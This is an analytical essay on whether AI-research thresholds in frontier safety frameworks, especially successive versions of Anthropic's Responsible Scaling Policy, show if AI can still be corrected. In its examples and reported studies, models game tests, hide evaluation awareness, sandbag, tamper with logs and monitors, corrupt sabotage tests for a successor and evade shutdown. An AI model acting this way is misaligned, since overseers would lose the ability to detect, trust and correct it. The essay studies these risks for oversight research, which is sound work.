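# AI research thresholds in frontier safety frameworks as signs of whether AI can still be corrected

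## What a threshold would have to show about correctable AI

A frontier safety framework sets out how an AI company will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds one. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted such a policy that September. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve frameworks existed by December 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

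Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, each of which joins a level to a test and a response. The company begins with a threat model, a plausible path from an AI model to a catastrophe, and works out what a model would have to be able to do for that path to open. That ability is the level. Evaluations then establish whether a given model has it, and if so the company owes the safeguards that it promised in advance. Biological weapons make a clear case. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quoted, one level was the ability to give significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree in making and using such a weapon. Trials that give novices access to the model supply evidence about the level, and a model that reaches it must have stronger protection against theft and misuse. (Anthropic revises the policy often. METR's *Published company policies*,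 an index, has since reached version 3.4, where the quoted text came from version 2.2.)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such arrangements "if-then commitments". Once the safeguards are in place, companies commonly analyse the remaining risk or write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable in a stated setting.

The dangers that frameworks most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A research threshold is a level that a company defines by how far AI can automate or accelerate AI research and development. The underlying concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, which then speed it up further. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define such levels, and Google DeepMind has also defined levels for a model's ability to use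 reasoning to get around oversight.

A weapons threshold is linked fairly directly to the harm it guards against, but a research threshold is less so. A company may learn that its model can do the work of a research team and still not know whether its staff would notice the model misbehaving, or could stop, retrain or replace it if they did. A system's correctability is how reliably people can do these things, and it could in principle rise or fall without any change in how good the company's models are at research.

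### The window and the dispute over whether it exists

The distinction matters most to people who hope to hand over part of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, to AI itself. *AI for AI safety* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) argues for doing so using two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI systems help companies build even better ones. In the safety loop, people apply AI systems they can use safely to safety work, which lets them safely use more capable systems. If the capabilities loop uses fast AI labour while safety work depends on scarce human labour, Carlsmith expects AI to advance beyond human control unless companies show a great deal of restraint.

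He therefore looks for a "sweet spot", a period of development in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but could not disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. In the "spicy zone" beyond it, the systems could take over, and people rely on them to choose not to. The strategy is to reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible and do a great deal of safety work during that time.

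The window is the period in which AI can do useful alignment research and is still correctable. It is closely related to the sweet spot, but probably narrower. A company could lose the ability to notice one model's misbehaviour long before any model could overpower humanity, so the window may close before the sweet spot ends.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sets the milestone of an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Humans may still supervise and check its work. He expects AI to master some of these tasks sooner than others. When an experiment or proof can show whether the work is good, people can train and check an AI much as they would in other sciences. Conceptual work will be harder to automate, because people can check it only by thinking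 hard about it. In capabilities research, by contrast, many tasks can be judged simply by whether a score went up. A company could therefore cross a research threshold because its models speed up engineering, before they are much use for alignment.

Whether AI can still be corrected determines when the window closes. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disputed the plan to have AI solve alignment, arguing that it gets the order wrong. In an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they say that solving alignment requires a deep understanding of intelligence, on which human scientists have made little progress in seventy years, and that an AI able to supply it would already be "smart enough to be dangerous, strategic, and deceptive". They add that humans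 could not tell the AI's honest solutions from its traps.

The two positions can be compared by treating capability as a single number, which Carlsmith acknowledges is a simplification. R is the level at which AI can do the alignment research that people need, and D is the level at which it could escape human control. Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of causing a loss of control would also be capable of top-level alignment research, so R ≤ D. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that any AI capable of the research is already dangerous, so D ≤ R. If both claims hold, R equals D, and there is no "sweet spot" where AI can do the research but cannot yet escape control. Carlsmith raises this possibility and does not rule it out. His inequality alone would not guarantee a window in which AI can do the research and still be corrected, because correctability can fail at a level below D.

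Much depends on how demanding the research is. According to the book, it takes an AI cleverer than humanity's geniuses. A reply on the Alignment Forum, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, puts R far lower, at agents that people can trust with machine-learning research tasks about a year long. Each generation would then have to align only a slightly more capable successor, and the AI labour available for oversight would grow as the systems do. Commenters objected that whether people can trust such agents is the question at issue, given that current models still cheat on one-hour programming tasks. They also objected that small losses compound. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, as one commenter supposed, its chance of surviving 35 steps is about 49% (0.98 to the power of 35).

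Neither side has measured R. The objection seems strongest for conceptual work, where human judgement is the only check, and weaker for experimental work, where a bad result can come to light. Even in experimental work, people could go wrong without any treachery by the AI. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the plan can fail without scheming, which is the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. They argue that honest research agents could still produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, because alignment research is full of fuzzy tasks that humans supervise poorly.

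Researchers' opinions have meanwhile diverged. *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), an article in the news outlet Transformer, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current methods would suffice, and that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article itself argues that some of the biggest problems remain far from solved. The closing window for correcting AI is less alarming to people who share the optimists' view, but they too would want to know if a system could no longer be corrected.

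### What correction depends on

The oldest technical treatment of correctable AI concerns whether the system itself would accept correction. Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong introduced the term corrigibility in a paper for a 2015 workshop. The abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), defines a corrigible system as one that goes along with whatever its makers see as a correction, even though a rational agent would by default have an incentive to resist. The incentive is instrumental. A system with almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone switches the system off or gives it a different goal, so avoiding both serves the goal it has. The four researchers tried to write down preferences for an agent with a shutdown button. It should shut down when someone presses the button, have no motive to prevent or cause the press, and pass the same behaviour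 on to any systems it builds. No proposal met all their requirements, and they left the problem "wide-open".

Corrigibility is a propensity rather than a capability, meaning that it describes what a system tends to do when it has a choice, not just what it can do. It contributes to correctability but does not guarantee it, because a corrigible system can still make mistakes that nobody catches. A system that resists correction may also be correctable if it lacks the skill to avoid it. Correctability depends on the model's propensities, its ability to subvert oversight, and the strength of that oversight.

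Suppose a system misbehaves. Let p be the probability that it then tries to avoid correction, and q the probability that the attempt succeeds. The chance that it escapes correction by resisting is p × q. Better training might lower p. q rises as the model becomes more able to subvert oversight and falls as oversight gets stronger. With invented figures of p = 1/100 and q = 1/20, the product is 1 in 2,000. If a more capable successor has the same propensities but succeeds half the time, the product rises tenfold to 1 in 200. Across a thousand independent episodes of misbehavior, the chance of at least one escape rises from about 39% to more than 99%. This calculation leaves out unintentional mistakes that overseers miss, the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe.

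A research threshold measures none of these quantities directly. Research skill probably does raise q, since a model that can write and debug training code also understands the systems that monitor it. But q depends more closely on other abilities, including situational awareness (the ability to discover and use facts about one's own deployment and oversight) and stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight unnoticed). A company can also weaken its oversight overnight, for instance by giving agents wider permissions, without any change in the model's test scores.

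Frameworks still have good reason to rest on capabilities. A model's capabilities limit the harm it could do, whatever its tendencies, and companies can measure them with some confidence. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in the passage that METR quotes, also has companies define their risk tiers by capabilities, and it allows but does not require them to add propensities. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Relying on capabilities is a sensible simplification for weapons, but it leaves out much of what matters for correctability. The table sets out the combinations that can result, using invented examples.

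| | System is correctable | System is not correctable |
|---|---|---|
| **Research threshold crossed** | A model does a month of laboratory work in a day. Staff see in its logs that it has been skipping control experiments, and they retrain it within the week. | A model runs a whole research programme in code that no employee can follow. It has altered the logging tool, and a shutdown order reaches only some of its copies. |
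| **Research threshold not crossed** | A coding assistant deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. A reviewer notices and restores the test. | An agent too weak to plan an experiment is good at finding stray passwords. It keeps itself running on a server that nobody watches. |

The window is in the top left-hand cell, if the research skill extends to alignment. Crossing a research threshold is therefore, by itself, better evidence that the window is opening than that it is closing. But a company that tracked only research skill would have no warning of the agent with the stray passwords.

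### When the model may recognise the test

Placing a real system in the table depends on tests, and models have become better at recognising them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability evaluation awareness and points out that evaluation results lose their validity if models behave differently in deployment. Tests of propensity are the most vulnerable, because good behaviour under observation may reveal little about behaviour elsewhere. On capability tests, a model can withhold a skill it has, which researchers call sandbagging, but it can seldom fake one it lacks. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, while a low score is weaker evidence that it has not.

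The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed thoughts about the test in the model's reasoning, and fell when they inserted such thoughts. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering a model's awareness of tests changed its behaviour by different amounts, and in different directions, from one model to another.

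In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. This is a correlation, and suspicion did not always lead to caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the "correct" response might be to refuse, but it guessed that the evaluators wanted the liquid poured, and poured it. A developer therefore cannot adjust a test result by a fixed amount to account for a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

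An apparent remedy is to read the chain of thought that many models write before they act and search it for signs of trouble. How well this works depends on monitorability, which *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) defines, following earlier work, as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a chosen property of an agent's actions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) breaks part of it down into legibility, whether a human can follow the written reasoning, and coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. A fall in either score would be an early warning that overseers were becoming less able to monitor the model's reasoning. High scores on both do not prove that a model is safe, since it might write out a harmless plan and then do something else.

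The UK's AI Security Institute has found a case in which model-written text was misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes the institute's comparison of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor Opus 4.6. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the model mentioned unprompted that it was being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A monitor that counted such mentions would have recorded a large drop in evaluation awareness, even though the share of evaluations the model could identify had more than tripled.

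### Four tests for a warning sign

A research threshold might still serve as a sign that the time left to correct AI is running out, if models' research skill and their ability to escape correction rise together closely enough. To be useful as a sign, a threshold must meet four conditions. Models must cross it early enough for people to act, but not far too early. Developers must be able to tell whether a model has crossed it, even if the model games evaluations. And crossing it must change what the developer does.

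Whether a threshold comes early enough depends on how long a company takes to respond. If a model crosses the threshold at time T, the company needs a period r to find out, decide and strengthen its oversight, and correctability fails at time C, then the sign comes in time only if T + r < C. The period r includes the gap between rounds of evaluations and the time needed to build new safeguards, which can be months. Fast progress shortens the time between T and C, and Carlsmith worries that companies may pass through the sweet spot so quickly that it makes no difference. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a threshold at the level of top alignment researchers necessarily comes too late. A much lower threshold, such as a modest speed-up of routine engineering, could still come in time.

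Lowering the threshold has drawbacks, so there is a limit to how early it should be crossed. A crossing that comes years before the danger doesn't help predict when the window for correcting AI will close, and a company that sees nothing go wrong afterward can argue for raising the threshold. Carlsmith adds that if the world has only a limited willingness to hold AI development back, a pause is more useful inside the sweet spot, because capable systems can use the time for safety work. He also notes that early restraint may make later restraint easier, through practice and the institutions it leaves behind. This possibility weakens the case against very early thresholds but doesn't remove it.

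Models can still game a threshold when they are measured on real work instead of staged tests. A company could measure how much its models speed up its own research, but Carlsmith warns that scheming models might sabotage or withhold safety research in particular. Such a model would do its best work on building better AI but appear mediocre at alignment. Its developer would see that the research threshold had been crossed but misjudge how much the model could help or harm safety. To account for gaming, a threshold needs either a measure the model cannot easily influence or a rule that, in doubtful cases, treats the threshold as crossed unless the developer can show otherwise.

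Even a well-timed and honest measurement is of little use if the developer doesn't act on it. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, eight included conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment. The most common responses to crossing a threshold are to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) against theft and to restrict what outside users can do with it. These are reasonable safeguards against outsiders, but they do much less about a research agent that works inside the company, with the company's own permissions, on the code that trains its successor. A developer could cross a research threshold, put all of these safeguards in place on schedule, and be no better able to notice or stop a misbehaving agent than before.

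## Anthropic's automated research threshold and its revisions

Anthropic has worded its research threshold five different ways since October 2024, and has also changed what it promises to do once the threshold is crossed. The early wordings set the threshold fairly low and attached a duty that bears directly on whether AI can still be corrected. The current wording, in version 3.4 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, sets it much higher. Most of what Anthropic now promises to do after crossing it is either already under way or depends on what competitors do.

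### The entry-level researcher

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, had no threshold for AI research but did have one for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced the replication threshold to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, and added a research threshold. A model would cross the new threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher or dramatically accelerate "effective scaling". This term combines growth in the computing power that goes into models and in how efficiently algorithms use that power.

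The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons. The company feared that such models could bring fast, unpredictable advances that outpaced its ability to evaluate and address new risks. It also thought they might give early warning that AI could automate research in other fields. The first reason is partly about whether AI can still be corrected, since a company that cannot assess its newest model in time will struggle to notice problems with it.

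Version 2.1, in March 2025, split the threshold into two levels. The lower level, AI R&D-4, covered the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, and the higher one covered dramatic acceleration. A system could have either ability without the other. Thousands of automated junior researchers might not speed up a company's research much if they had to wait months for computing power or good ideas. A system that cannot do any one person's job might still speed up everyone's work.

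Once a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had mitigated them. Its thinking is visible in a note to version 2.2, from May 2025, where it wrote that the dangers at AI R&D-4 generally did not involve theft of the model's weights, and instead involved "AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage". Crossing a threshold for research skill therefore triggered what was in effect a safety case about the model's propensities. This is probably because a model that can do a researcher's job is likely to get a researcher's permissions, which makes its tendencies matter a great deal.

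Anthropic never declared AI R&D-4 crossed while the duty was in force, but it did publish a practice report on the models it had deployed as of summer 2025. The report found a very low but "not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR and an internal team each reviewed it. On 10 February 2026, the company acknowledged that the level was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, it introduced a new policy that no longer included the level.

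### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

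In a post that accompanied the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with leading it to build better safeguards against weapons misuse, and said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly had not happened. Models came close to thresholds without clearly passing them, and the available tests could not show whether they had passed. In biology, studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.

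The post gives two further reasons. Government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and the safeguards required at the higher levels might be impossible for any single company to implement. On the second point, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

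Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. One executive, in remarks to TIME that Semafor quotes, doubted that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

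In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had broken its old promises in practice, but he still considers them broken. He argues that people had relied on the promises, and that withdrawing them makes it harder to trust Anthropic in the future and harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other. According to thezvi, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals are a better strategy.

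Anthropic's argument from competition is serious when a safeguard means stopping work. It is weaker for duties that would only slightly reduce a company's lead, and the affirmative case on misalignment looks like one of those, since Anthropic had already produced a practice version. The company must still cover misalignment in the Risk Reports it now publishes every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. Under a separate threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, it also recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not commit serious sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it, whereas its old policy required the affirmative case.

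### Replacing the whole research staff

Version 3.0 described the acceleration as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers noticed that this could refer to how fast AI capabilities improve or to how productive researchers are. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, on 2 April. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 dealt with other matters, and Anthropic revised the threshold again in version 3.4, on 8 July.

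Under version 3.4, Anthropic can cross the threshold by either of two routes. It crosses by the substitution route if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $4 billion a year would cross the threshold, but models that needed $6 billion would not. The route depends only on what the models could do, so Anthropic could cross the threshold without dismissing anyone.

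This threshold is far higher than the 2024 one, which was set at replacing one entry-level researcher. A fleet of AI systems that could replace nineteen in every twenty researchers would not meet it, even if only the remaining people still understood the training code. The research staff presumably include Anthropic's alignment researchers, so a fleet that met the threshold would have much of the skill of Carlsmith's "alignment MVP", though the definition doesn't require it to do the work safely.

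### Doubling the pace of progress

The acceleration route concerns progress across models rather than the skill of any one model, and it has three conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which aggregate AI capabilities improve. Automated research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity. And the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

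The policy defines a doubled rate as two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, computing power grows 3-fold in a baseline year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so the effective scaleup is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Because growth compounds, two such years give 9 × 9 = 81-fold, and a company that has doubled its pace achieves that in one year. In general, if the scaleup is G in the year of interest and B in a baseline year, the pace is ln G ÷ ln B times the baseline, which is exactly 2 when G is 81 and B is 9.

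Doubling researchers' productivity would normally achieve much less. Suppose that computing power still grows 3-fold, because faster researchers do not make chips arrive sooner, and, generously, that doubled productivity doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. Algorithms then improve 9-fold instead of 3-fold, so the total scaleup is 27-fold and the overall pace is only 1.5 times the baseline. The effect is smaller if research has diminishing returns. For example, if doubled effort multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by the square root of two, about 1.41, the total scaleup is about 14-fold and the overall pace is about 1.2 times the baseline.

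The threshold is demanding. If computing power still grows 3-fold, an 81-fold scaleup in one year requires algorithms to improve 27-fold, which usually takes three years. Under the square-root assumption, tripling the pace in this way would take nine times the research effort. The exponent is invented, but effort will have to grow by more than the pace does wherever research has to wait for hardware or experiments.

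METR found a wide gap of this kind when it spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to the most capable internal model reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews and may well be too high, but even half that figure would leave a wide gap.

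### When AI only keeps up the pace

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared the company's progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 keeps that comparison but also requires the pace to be double the fastest rate the company has observed without such help over at least three model generations. The trend must now seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas Version 3.1 required only that it "could lead" to this.

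The added comparison excludes cases in which AI makes up for a slowdown. If the easy improvements ran out, progress without AI might fall from 9-fold to 3-fold a year, and AI tools might bring it back up to 9-fold. AI would then have doubled the pace, since ln 9 ÷ ln 3 = 2. A company applying version 3.1 would count that doubling, but under version 3.4 it would not, because 9-fold only equals the old record. The table covers this case and three others, using a record of 9-fold a year without AI. It omits the conditions on cause and future trend.

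| Yearly scaleup without AI | Yearly scaleup with AI | Pace relative to no AI | Pace relative to the record | Doubled under 3.1? | Doubled under 3.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 81-fold | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 3 | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| 27-fold | 81-fold | 1.33 | 2 | No | No |

The 27-fold case with a 3-fold background is perhaps the most surprising, because the company has not crossed the threshold even though AI has tripled the pace and the company is moving 50% faster than it ever did without AI. In the bottom row, most of the speed comes from something other than AI, such as a surge of investment.

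Anthropic defends the exclusion by arguing that the threshold should catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If outside factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, there may be good reason to expect steady progress instead of a runaway. This argument is sound with respect to speed, because a company whose models improve at a steady rate has about as long as before to find and respond to a problem.

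However, it leaves out how much the company depends on AI. If AI restores the pace from 3-fold to 9-fold, a company that stopped using it would need two years to achieve what now takes one. If its monitors picked up signs that the main research model was tampering with experiments, withdrawing the model for three months would mean losing half the progress expected in that time, while rivals kept theirs running. Managers would have a strong motive to explain the signs away, or to patch the behaviour and hope that was enough. Staff who no longer do the research themselves may also lose the practice they need to check it. And if the suspect model wrote the monitoring tools, taking it out of service removes some of the expertise needed to investigate it.

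Dependence makes correction harder but not impossible. A company could keep an older, better-understood model on standby and rehearse working without the newest one. It could then shut down the newest model and lose time and money but keep control. Judging whether dependence had become dangerous would require knowing how long the company could manage without its newest model and whether it had ever tried. The acceleration route covers neither. Anthropic's separate threshold for high-stakes settings includes heavy reliance on AI among its conditions, so the policy partly addresses the problem.

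Anthropic's other published figures come closer to measuring how much the company depends on AI. *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Claude was contributing large pieces of work to about 90% of the company's research and development and leading 26% of it, under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering. These numbers could rise steadily for a year while the pace of progress stayed the same.

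### Why the threshold is hard to measure

Anthropic concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One difficulty is that the rate of progress without AI is hypothetical, because nobody can measure how fast Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 without Claude. The record rate is historical, but it has to come from before AI contributed significantly, and people can disagree about when that period ended. The policy also doesn't name an index of aggregate capabilities, so whether the threshold has been met may depend on which index the company picks.

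Even with an agreed index, the result can be too imprecise to use. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the data fit a true value on either side of 2. In the policy's example, that interval corresponds to a yearly scaleup of between 27-fold and about 470-fold. The policy requires only that automation be a "plausible" cause, so cases where the cause is in doubt tend to count as crossing the threshold. It makes no similar allowance for doubt about whether progress has doubled.

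Benchmark scores also lag, because they reflect research that the company has already finished. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how Anthropic described this problem to investors as it prepared to go public. In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had happened before.

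The words "or expect" let Anthropic avoid the delay, and it has used them. On 10 November 2026 it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress instead of what it had observed from current models. A forecast gives the company more time to prepare than a measurement would, but is harder for anyone else to check. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Zinner also notes that METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not communicate because of Anthropic's redactions.

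### What crossing obliges Anthropic to do

Version 3.4 lists several of Anthropic's plans alongside the threshold. The company will pursue "moonshot" research into protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers. It will develop internal testing that finds more ways round its safeguards than all the participants combined in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding them. It will systematically assess Claude's behaviour and propensities, using interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and deliberate attempts to fool its own auditing methods. It will also publish its progress in externally reviewed Risk Reports.

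Of Anthropic's plans, the "eyes on everything" state is the most relevant to correctability. The company would collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, training that departs from its published principles, and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. If this works, staff would be more likely to notice a research agent misbehaving inside the company. Noticing the agent would not guarantee that they could stop it, and the monitoring can be no more reliable than the models that search the logs.

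These plans do not depend on the threshold being met. A footnote says that the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy. Many of the details are in the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals with their own target dates. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments". It had launched the moonshot projects by April 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the internal testing goal on 6 October, five weeks before it declared the threshold met. That goal concerned safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, so meeting it did little to help detect a misaligned agent.

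80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the plans as steps that Anthropic intends to have taken by the time it reaches the threshold. The advantage of this arrangement is that safeguards that already exist shorten the response. But it also means that crossing the threshold makes less difference. If Anthropic is behind on a goal at that point, the policy does not require it to stop until it catches up.

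The industry-wide recommendations are stricter. At the threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models will not make any outsiders, including teams backed by leading states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It should argue the same about malicious employees with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. It should also argue that its models do not have dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own.

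That argument about the models is the closest successor to the affirmative case of 2025. It has to show, to a high standard of evidence, that catastrophe is unlikely, while the affirmative case only had to identify the most immediate misalignment risks and explain the company's mitigations. But the new argument applies at a much later stage of automation, and Anthropic does not commit to producing it.

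The policy connects the threshold to correctability most directly in a warning that accompanies this recommendation. By the time AI systems reach the threshold, they may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, and they may be very good at deception. Developers should therefore examine whether "much of the key evidence is suspect due to the possibility of manipulation". For example, a research model might write the test for sabotage, run it on its successor and summarise the results for the safety team. To help the successor pass, it could choose easy cases or leave out an unfavourable result, and the safety team would see no sign of a problem in the summary.

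Anthropic is right to attach this warning to research skill, since the models best able to produce safety evidence are also well placed to corrupt it. The policy recommends very high standards of evidence but does not explain how people could meet them if they could no longer reproduce the work. The unintentional mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues describe would pose the same problem.

### When Anthropic would delay

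In Appendix A of version 3.4, Anthropic makes commitments to delay that depend on its competitors. The commitments cover "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross the research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will delay development and deployment as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

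Neither commitment covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards. That situation worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy, and it is probably the one in which a pause would be hardest to sustain. Anthropic is committed to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell, so it may proceed in doubtful cases. The company does say that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so.

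The other formal consequence is external review, which Anthropic must obtain whenever a Risk Report covers highly capable models and has redactions so significant that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The reviewer receives a nearly complete copy, has no financial interest in Anthropic, and comments publicly on the reasoning and the redactions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review at any time.

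Anthropic has arranged such reviews before being required to. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it supplied a private version of its August report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The requirement is one of the more useful consequences of crossing the threshold because an outsider with that much access can catch reasoning that the company's own staff have overlooked.

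However, the acceleration route concerns a company's rate of progress, while the delay and review rules apply to highly capable models. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on models still to come. Read literally, the rules would still not require external review of a Risk Report that covered only existing models. The delay rules are broader because they also apply when a highly capable model is imminent. Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" of its determination.

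As of 12 November, Zinner found no entry on Anthropic's policy page later than the August risk report, so version 3.4 was apparently still in force. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the company was considering a policy update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, and did not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

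The clearest delays so far have come from outside the policy's formal rules. On 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help to improve later ones. He also postponed the initial training of the next model by at least six weeks to allow more security work. The 14-day wait bears quite directly on whether AI can still be corrected, because it gives people time to examine a model before it starts to shape its successor. Amodei himself recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

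## Anthropic's verdicts on its own models

Between November 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic assessed several new Claude models against whichever research threshold was in force, and concluded each time that the model had not crossed it. On 10 November 2026 it declared that the threshold had been met. During the same year it raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe, for a reason that it said had little to do with research skill.

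### Why the early threshold became hard to rule out

Until February 2026, the level that mattered in practice was AI R&D-4, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's whole job. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it. The company added that confidently ruling the level out was becoming increasingly difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already noted the problem in November, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. (A system card is the document of test results that accompanies a model's release.)

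A model that fails a suite of research tasks can't do a researcher's job, but passing the suite doesn't show that it can. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 described the model as highly capable, but not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours, and as reliable at a much smaller set of simpler tasks. Whether such a model could replace a junior researcher depends on how serious its mistakes are and who catches them, which benchmark scores don't measure. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that the autonomy tests had become "fully saturated", meaning that models score too near the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them, and that Anthropic was going on "vibes".

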